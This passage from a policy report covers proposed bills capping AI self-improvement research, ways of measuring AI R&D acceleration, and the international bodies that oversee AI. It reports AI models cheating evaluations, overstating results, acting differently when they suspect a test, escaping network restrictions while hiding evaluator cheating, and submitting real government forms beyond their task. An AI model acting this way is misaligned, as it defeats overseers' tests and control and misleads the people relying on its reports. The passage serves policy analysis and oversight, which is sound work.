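Some people who share the sponsors' worries think they went too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but not a permanent ban by one country (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors and told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

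In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. He thought some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to the larger bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. A skinny bill would drop most of the controversial provisions, but its drafters would still have to decide what counts as recursive self-improvement.

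It is hard to define what a ban should cover. If a company's AI writes most of the code for its next model and engineers approve each change, the company could argue that a ban on models that improve themselves doesn't apply, because its engineers are doing the improving. A ban on the capacity to automate research would make the same model illegal even if customers used it only to learn French.

SB 27 avoids both problems by regulating what the company does. It would cap the share of compute that the largest developers put into frontier AI research. It would also make them wait after training a model before using it to automate that research, though they could sell it to customers immediately. Biologists' rules similarly restrict particular experiments but not the use of microscopes.

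The California bill has weaknesses of its own. It does not yet set the cap or the length of the waiting period. Each developer could choose how to count its operations, and would choose the method that made its research share look small. The most serious gap, according to Lifland and colleagues, is that both limits exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP today will fall below that threshold in about eleven months. A company could then avoid the waiting period by doing its research with a newer, smaller model.

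Lifland and colleagues want AI development to slow down, so they mostly looked for ways the bill was too weak. Others fear that the bill would be too strong, or that American rules alone would help rivals abroad. Casar told Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Both federal proposals would have the government pursue agreements with other countries. Those countries would want to know whether American companies were complying, and they could not learn from a count of chips how much of a company's computing went to AI research.

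### When a general model does a specialist's work

Rules for a particular line of AI work can miss some of that work if it moves to a different kind of system. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialized biology models usually do this work, and they still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about 11% of the designs bound their targets.

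An 11% success rate is useful because a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds, if each design's chance is independent. Binding is often an early step towards a drug, and most proteins that bind something are harmless. But a rule that covered only specialized biology models would not have covered GPT-6.

The United States briefly had a reporting rule that set a stricter limit for biological models but could miss general models able to do the same work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a limit a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither limit would have required a report on a general model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, however well it designed proteins.

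Evolutionary computation has changed in a similar way. When Lehman wrote about it in 2019, it was a fairly distinct field with its own methods. Six years later, Sheth and colleagues described researchers using large language models to steer the search towards results people would find interesting. A law written in 2019 for "evolutionary" systems would have left regulators arguing about whether it covered these newer systems.

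One reply is to define the line of work by what a system can do. A rule could cover any AI that can design a protein to bind a chosen target, whatever its developer trained it on. That would include GPT-6, but Belfield's worry also applies here, because developers may not know of an ability until after training. A general model also has so many abilities that it could fall under dozens of such rules at once. The Sanders-Casar list already has this difficulty with six traits.

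A more promising reply combines general and specific rules. Every large model would face a common set of tests, and a worrying result in one field would bring in specialists and trigger duties specific to that field. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* could be a starting point for the general rules, since it would have the Energy Secretary set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. The specific rules could apply where a design becomes a physical object. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, whoever or whatever designed it. But Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that toxins redesigned by AI could get past such screening, and that the fix they helped develop caught most but not all of them.

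The combination still depends on someone keeping the tests and lists up to date, but a mistake in one layer matters less. For example, a general model that no biology rule mentioned would still have to undergo the biology tests.

### Gaps, duplicate rules and friendly reviewers

Oversight of a particular line of work can miss related work that falls outside its rules. In 2018 a Canadian team published an account of how it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA. An American company had paid for the work. Horsepox was not on the US list of dangerous germs, and US oversight policy mainly covered institutions that took federal money. SB 27 could leave a similar gap. Lifland and colleagues note that a start-up could do AI research with a large developer's newest model without being subject to the waiting period or the cap, and the results might get back to the developer.

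Overlapping rules can also duplicate paperwork and leave gaps in testing. A company in California that used one large model to design medicines might answer to a biosafety committee, the Food and Drug Administration, a new federal AI agency and the state, each with its own form. More seriously, each office may assume that another has tested the model for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by naming one office to lead and letting the others use its results. Shared definitions would also help, and the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in SB 27 already matches the one in the EU's AI Act.

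Specialist oversight needs experts, most of whom work in the field they would oversee, used to work there or hope to. Scientists on a university's biosafety committee review their colleagues' work. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because it lacked the staff to do it all itself. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would find it even harder to recruit experts, because the companies it oversees can pay them so much more.

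Khanna's auditors would work inside the laboratories but report directly to the agency. American nuclear regulators similarly station inspectors at power plants, and move them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Khanna also says he based his bill on talks with safety non-profits, including METR and MIRI, rather than on what AI executives asked for (Stan). That keeps the industry from writing its own rules, but non-profits have aims too, and MIRI wants to halt the most advanced development. A panel drawn only from such groups would probably consider almost every step dangerous, while one drawn only from the companies might consider hardly any dangerous. A mixed panel would disagree more often, and it should publish its votes. The 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper at least showed outsiders how divided the experts were.

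## How can progress in a line of AI work be measured?

A panel of specialists needs figures before it can decide whether a company's research has become dangerous. Suppose a law requires a developer to notify the government once AI does most of its research. Officials can't apply that rule until they can measure AI's share of the work. They also need early warning, because hiring auditors and preparing a response takes months. Once the rule is in force, they must keep measuring to learn whether it has slowed the research or only changed what the company calls it.

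These figures can change quickly. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimated that the company's model Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. A regulator that received one report a year could have missed the entire rise.

### The 2021 proposal, and who measures now

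In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have, and pay research institutions to do some of the work. Companies were developing and deploying AI faster than traditional governance could follow, and officials lacked detailed, timely information about it. They suggested, for example, counting research papers by country to see where a nation led and where it lagged. They warned that without such monitoring, private companies would exploit the gap to deploy harmful technology, and governments would have no tools to respond.

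Five years later, people measure much of what the proposal asked for, but most of them work outside government. Epoch AI tracks test scores, and METR estimates how long a task a model can complete. The most revealing figures come from the companies themselves, including Anthropic, which Clark helped found in the year of the proposal. *The Closing Window* (2026) still asks governments to require reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, with particular attention to the automation of AI research. It warns that without these reports, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

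### Four kinds of indicator

Inputs are the resources developers put into their research, such as chips, money and staff. They usually grow before the results appear, so they can give early warning, and outsiders can estimate some of them from sales records and buildings. But they are a poor guide to the results themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high.

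A company can also relabel its inputs. If a rule limits the compute used to make models more capable, the company has a reason to call some of that work safety research. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition meant to make this harder. It would rather count a harmless activity than miss a relevant one, and it ignores work that needs little compute. Counting everything an AI company does would be simpler, but the limit would then cover safety research too, and the company could not use its remaining compute for it.

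Benchmark scores come from fixed sets of problems with known answers, so they are easy to repeat and to compare across models. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. The writer Benjamin Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September, as Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

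The benchmark recorded the surge that forecasters missed, but it can't measure much further progress, because even a model far better than today's could gain only six points. Another complication, present from the start, is that OpenAI paid for the original problems and had access to most of them and their solutions, though Epoch AI kept some back. A high score also shows only that a model can solve problems somebody else has chosen, and choosing problems is a large part of research.

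Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which can keep rising after individual tests reach their ceilings. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the index's best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. METR's data on task length suggested a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

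A claim that AI is progressing "twice as fast" is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale, while no AI measure has equal units in this sense. Suppose the best score rises by 10 points one year and 20 the next. Someone could rescale the index so that the two gains were equal and every model kept its rank, and neither version would be more correct than the other.

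The length of tasks a model can complete is easier to picture. METR has skilled people do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. The chance of success falls along a curve:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task, and reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can leave the model unsupervised for two working days.

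The method is also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. According to an Anthropic essay that 53AI reposted, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. Timing each longer task means paying experts to spend days on it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

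Effects in real use are the hardest indicator for a developer to inflate through clever testing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, measures these effects by revenue, because customers presumably pay for what helps them. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he charted grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and early in 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. But revenue also grows when a company finds new customers for an old model, and it does not reflect progress in models that have not left the laboratory.

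Employers can instead grade models on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index. A regulator relying on the index alone would have missed this gap. However, experts had to grade everything by hand, and the results describe one small research organization.

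### One number for the whole frontier

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different measure, the "pretraining loss" of the company's models since GPT-3.5. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a better model has a lower loss. If p is always one in four, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options, which researchers call a perplexity of 4.

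Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, but he also explained why a limit on loss alone would not work. The main problem is that loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives these figures, with capability measured on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

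| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.9 on loss would have allowed o3 and banned GPT-4.5, the weaker model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan warns that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to progress. Developers could also change their reported loss by altering the training data or the format of the test.

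*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could game a limit based on a model's measured loss. The company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, and its measured loss would be infinite because −log(0) is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It would be unclear whether some changes counted as gaming, such as a switch to predicting several pieces of text at once.

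Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep finding better algorithms under the limit, then use them all at once when it ended. They favour the proposal anyway, because even a temporary slowdown would give people more time and others could improve the standard later. Kaplan prefers to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offers to share data on them with OpenAI and other developers. His own figures support combining them, since a regulator who tracked only loss would have missed the jump from GPT-4o to o3.

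### How much AI research does AI do?

People who fear recursive self-improvement worry most about the third item on Kaplan's list, and the published evidence on that item looks contradictory. Anthropic's 26% figure counts work that Claude led under human supervision, and it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic's figures for code are much larger. The company reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), Anthropic reported more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter, and Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September. The two multiples may not measure quite the same thing. If they do,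 output per engineer rose more than fivefold within months, which is probably better evidence that code has become easier to produce than that research has sped up.

The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

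METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI's share is hard to establish because progress can speed up for other reasons. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people had invented.

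AI models working alone have done badly in tests. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but they already knew of the technique, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

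In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had answered the questions judged the agents' results and rejected both.

These findings can all be true because METR studied a company whose staff use AI, while the other two teams studied AI doing the work that people still do. Consider a project that takes 100 days, with 70 spent on engineering and 30 on choosing and interpreting experiments. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster and does nothing else, the project takes 37 days, so research runs 2.7 times as fast even though people still choose and interpret every experiment. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important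 parts of model training, and Claude could lead 26% of Anthropic's work without leading those parts.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the acceleration in capability growth implies an even larger acceleration in algorithmic progress. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

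Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). With no extra compute, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. She raises her guess to about ten times as much because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

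A tenfold gain would not be possible in the imaginary project above, because even if AI did the engineering instantly, the other 30 days would limit the speed-up to 3.3 times. Either AI already helps people a great deal with the thinking, or Cotra's simple model overestimates the labour needed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that some recent progress came because reinforcement learning made models easier to improve, which would reduce the labour needed. He still considers the report strong evidence that AI will fully automate its own research sooner than he had thought, though he thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress later. The evidence for a twofold acceleration at Anthropic is decent, but the tenfold figure is a guess that builds on it.

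### A trigger that a regulator could defend

Anthropic's safety policy already has a trigger of this kind. As Cotra describes it, the trigger requires that progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the automation of research is a plausible cause.

The dispute over whether Anthropic has reached the threshold shows that a single number can be a fragile measure of progress. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*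 (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

An interval that runs from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A regulator could instead base a company's duties on the ends of the interval. The company would have to notify the government and admit auditors when the upper end of an independent estimate reached 2, and would need permission to continue when the lower end did. On METR's figures, Anthropic would now have to notify the government and admit auditors, but would not need permission to continue.

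The first rule discourages companies from withholding data, because a less certain estimate has a wider interval, which brings the auditors in sooner. The second rule encourages withholding, because more uncertainty keeps the lower end of the interval down, so the regulator should treat a refusal to share data as if the company had crossed the line. The law would also need to fix the index and the baseline period in advance. Since no index has equal units, the regulator should seek a second kind of evidence before stopping anyone's research. One option is a new version of Epoch AI's test, using a human discovery that nobody has published yet.

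### Biased graders, cheating and suspicion

Any such trigger gives a company a reason to report low figures, though a company that sells its models as brilliant researchers also has a reason to report high ones. Using AI graders doesn't remove the bias. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about the 26%.

Models can also cheat on the tests. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as successes would reward the model for breaking the rules, but it might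 have solved some of the tasks honestly, so counting them all as failures could understate its ability.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model an AI agent that improves itself by evolutionary search. They prove that if the test rewards slightly the wrong thing, trying more variants makes the agent settle on the wrong behaviour faster, even as its score improves. The model is simple, but it describes a serious risk for automated research. An AI that improves itself against a flawed benchmark could report excellent progress for a long time while settling on the wrong behaviour.

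Cheating on a test leaves traces, but a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may leave none. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't prove that the model acted differently as a result. But suppose it behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves once in every 100 ordinary cases. A thousand tests would almost certainly catch it if it suspected nothing, but if only 40 of them show its normal behaviour, the chance falls to about 33%. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than it believed.

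### What an outside measurer needs to see

In October METR reviewed that report too, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

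For this review, the reviewers had only the internal version of the report, but it included examples missing from the public version that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

METR's team for the November assessment saw far more, including models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone with data only on public models could believe that there had been one jump and no lasting acceleration. That reading doesn't hold once the internal models are included. An outside measurer therefore needs access to a company's best model, whether or not it has been released.

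A tester also needs to see how a model reaches its answers. For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. Without the reasoning, METR would have found it harder to tell a solution from a trick. To assess a whole line of work, an evaluator also needs the company's records of compute and experiments, and time with the people who ran the experiments. Anthropic has begun to provide this kind of access. In October it gave six METR staff company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

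Access is less useful if the measurer can't publish what it finds. Anthropic had no veto over METR's conclusions in the November assessment, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's account of much of that evidence. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though one member of the team had declined a job offer from the company. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

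IAEA inspectors also keep secrets, but they have a legal right to inspect, whereas METR works by invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because those four agreed to take part. To enforce a trigger, a regulator would need a legal right to the unredacted evidence and auditors who could return without depending on the company's goodwill.

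## Which institutions oversee advanced AI now, and could they become an agency?

An agency like the IAEA would need a legal right to inspect AI companies, scientific findings that governments share, common standards, regular reports from companies, consequences for anyone who refuses to comply, and benefits that make membership worthwhile. Various institutions now provide some of these, but no body that includes both the United States and China can inspect a frontier AI developer.

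### Scientific advice from the UN

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to give governments a common account of the evidence. Its 40 members began a three-year term on 12 February 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). They publish a report each year on the risks and benefits of non-military AI, with shorter briefs in between. They can describe policy options but do not tell governments which to choose.

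Governments have much less say over this panel than over the IPCC. During each IPCC assessment, which takes six or seven years, governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve summaries. Nobody at the UN approves the AI panel's findings. Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. According to his Council on Foreign Relations article, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, those countries wanted governments to have more influence over the panel, but richer countries fiercely opposed this.

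Independence makes the panel faster, but governments can more easily dismiss findings they had no part in. The panel is also not entirely independent of industry. Oweke notes that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and that the founding resolution did not settle how the panel should make its rules of procedure. The IPCC's rules of procedure cover conflicts of interest.

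*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026), the first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It reports that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

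Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to do so. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), published by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, and it made no recommendations.

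Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal and weak rules, which logically led to harmful shortcuts, and that the obvious remedy is to hold the company liable. The panel also blamed neglected cybersecurity basics, so the two sides partly agree. They differ over whether a careful company would face the same danger as its agents became more capable.

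OpenAI's training records would help answer that. The panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and published research, and has no power to demand more.

### A forum for every country

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the panel's reports are meant to inform, held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will hold its second in New York in May 2027. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that, by Guterres's count, 111 of the countries at the first session had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Every country can speak at the Dialogue, but it cannot make binding rules.

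Guterres went further on 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he called for a framework within a year. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help carrying out the rules for countries that need it. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework covers much of what an agency would do but does not include a penalty for refusing.

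At the summit, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted AI models to be sold only if buyers could cut them off in an emergency. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

The force of Macron's threat would depend on the size of the market a company stood to lose. A company would hardly notice losing its customers in Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but it could not easily give up the European Union, which has about 450 million.

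Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, up from three in 2017. But international regulation still looked distant because the United States and China were competing for the lead, according to *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post.

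### China's organization and the benefits of joining

Mills cites an estimate by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, that researchers and developers across all 54 African countries have fewer than 1,000 graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would need about eight years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of these countries would lose nothing by promising not to train frontier models and would benefit greatly from a promise of computing power.

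Most of what the UN can offer is still only planned. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI, and participants in Bridgetown suggested that governments, businesses and charities pay for shared regional pools of chips. Mills doubts whether the fund will ever receive substantial money.

China has moved faster, launching the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 signatories, mostly low- and middle-income countries. Mills says it emphasizes technology transfer and development, whereas Western-led bodies stress safety and rights. WAICO had many potential members, since a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance.

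WAICO therefore resembles the promotional half of the IAEA's mandate, without the safeguards. If a country can get chips and training from WAICO without admitting inspectors, it has less reason to join an agency that requires them. But if China ever agreed to inspections, it could use WAICO to bring its partners in.

### Institutes that test by invitation

Governments have made more technical progress through their AI safety institutes. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes. China is not a member. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes their work well.

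Members test the same models, sometimes in several languages, and compare their methods. An agency would need this groundwork, because two honest inspectors who test a model differently may disagree about it. Singapore has also brought researchers together to agree on what still needs research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the result of a meeting in May, pays more attention to AI agents and misuse than the 2025 version did.

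The network depends on the goodwill of governments and companies. The United States has already withdrawn from its commitments to joint testing, and even Britain's institute cannot force a developer to hand over a model.

### The European Commission's legal powers

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

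It can start by demanding documents. If those are not enough, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and to ask for access to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

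These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but they fall short of what an international inspectorate would need. The Commission's experts would examine models they already knew about, so they would be unlikely to discover a secret training run. The Act does not apply to AI made only for military or national security purposes. It also mainly covers models on the European market, so it might not cover a developer's best model if the developer kept it at home for its own research.

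China also regulates its developers. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. But American officials have no way to confirm what a Chinese regulator found, and Chinese officials have no part in choosing the Commission's experts.

### Who learns of an accident

The UN panel noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognize every pattern. The attack on Hugging Face showed that the reporting rules are incomplete. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited in scope, and GovAI concludes that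 they left important questions open.

The US government has begun to ask for reports as well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

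After the disclosure, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of its members is designing a process for the reports. But the detailed guidance that federal agencies published the same week is voluntary, and officials heard about the visa applications because Anthropic chose to tell them.

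### Auditors that the companies hire

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

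By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The Accord is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have standards to audit. Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

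Auditors can do useful work for the company that pays them. American companies hire their own financial auditors, and investors mostly rely on the results. But the law prescribes what the companies' books must contain, and investors can sue an auditor who misleads them. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress also created a public board to inspect the auditors. The AI companies' auditors will start work without most of these safeguards.

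Suppose an auditor finds that a company has switched off a monitoring system because it was slowing down research. The auditor would presumably tell the company's managers and its board committee, but the published deadlines don't require anyone to tell the government or the public. In Europe, the Commission could demand the records, order the company to restore the system and fine it if it refused. An international inspectorate could tell other governments what had happened, when they might otherwise assume the worst or follow the company's example.

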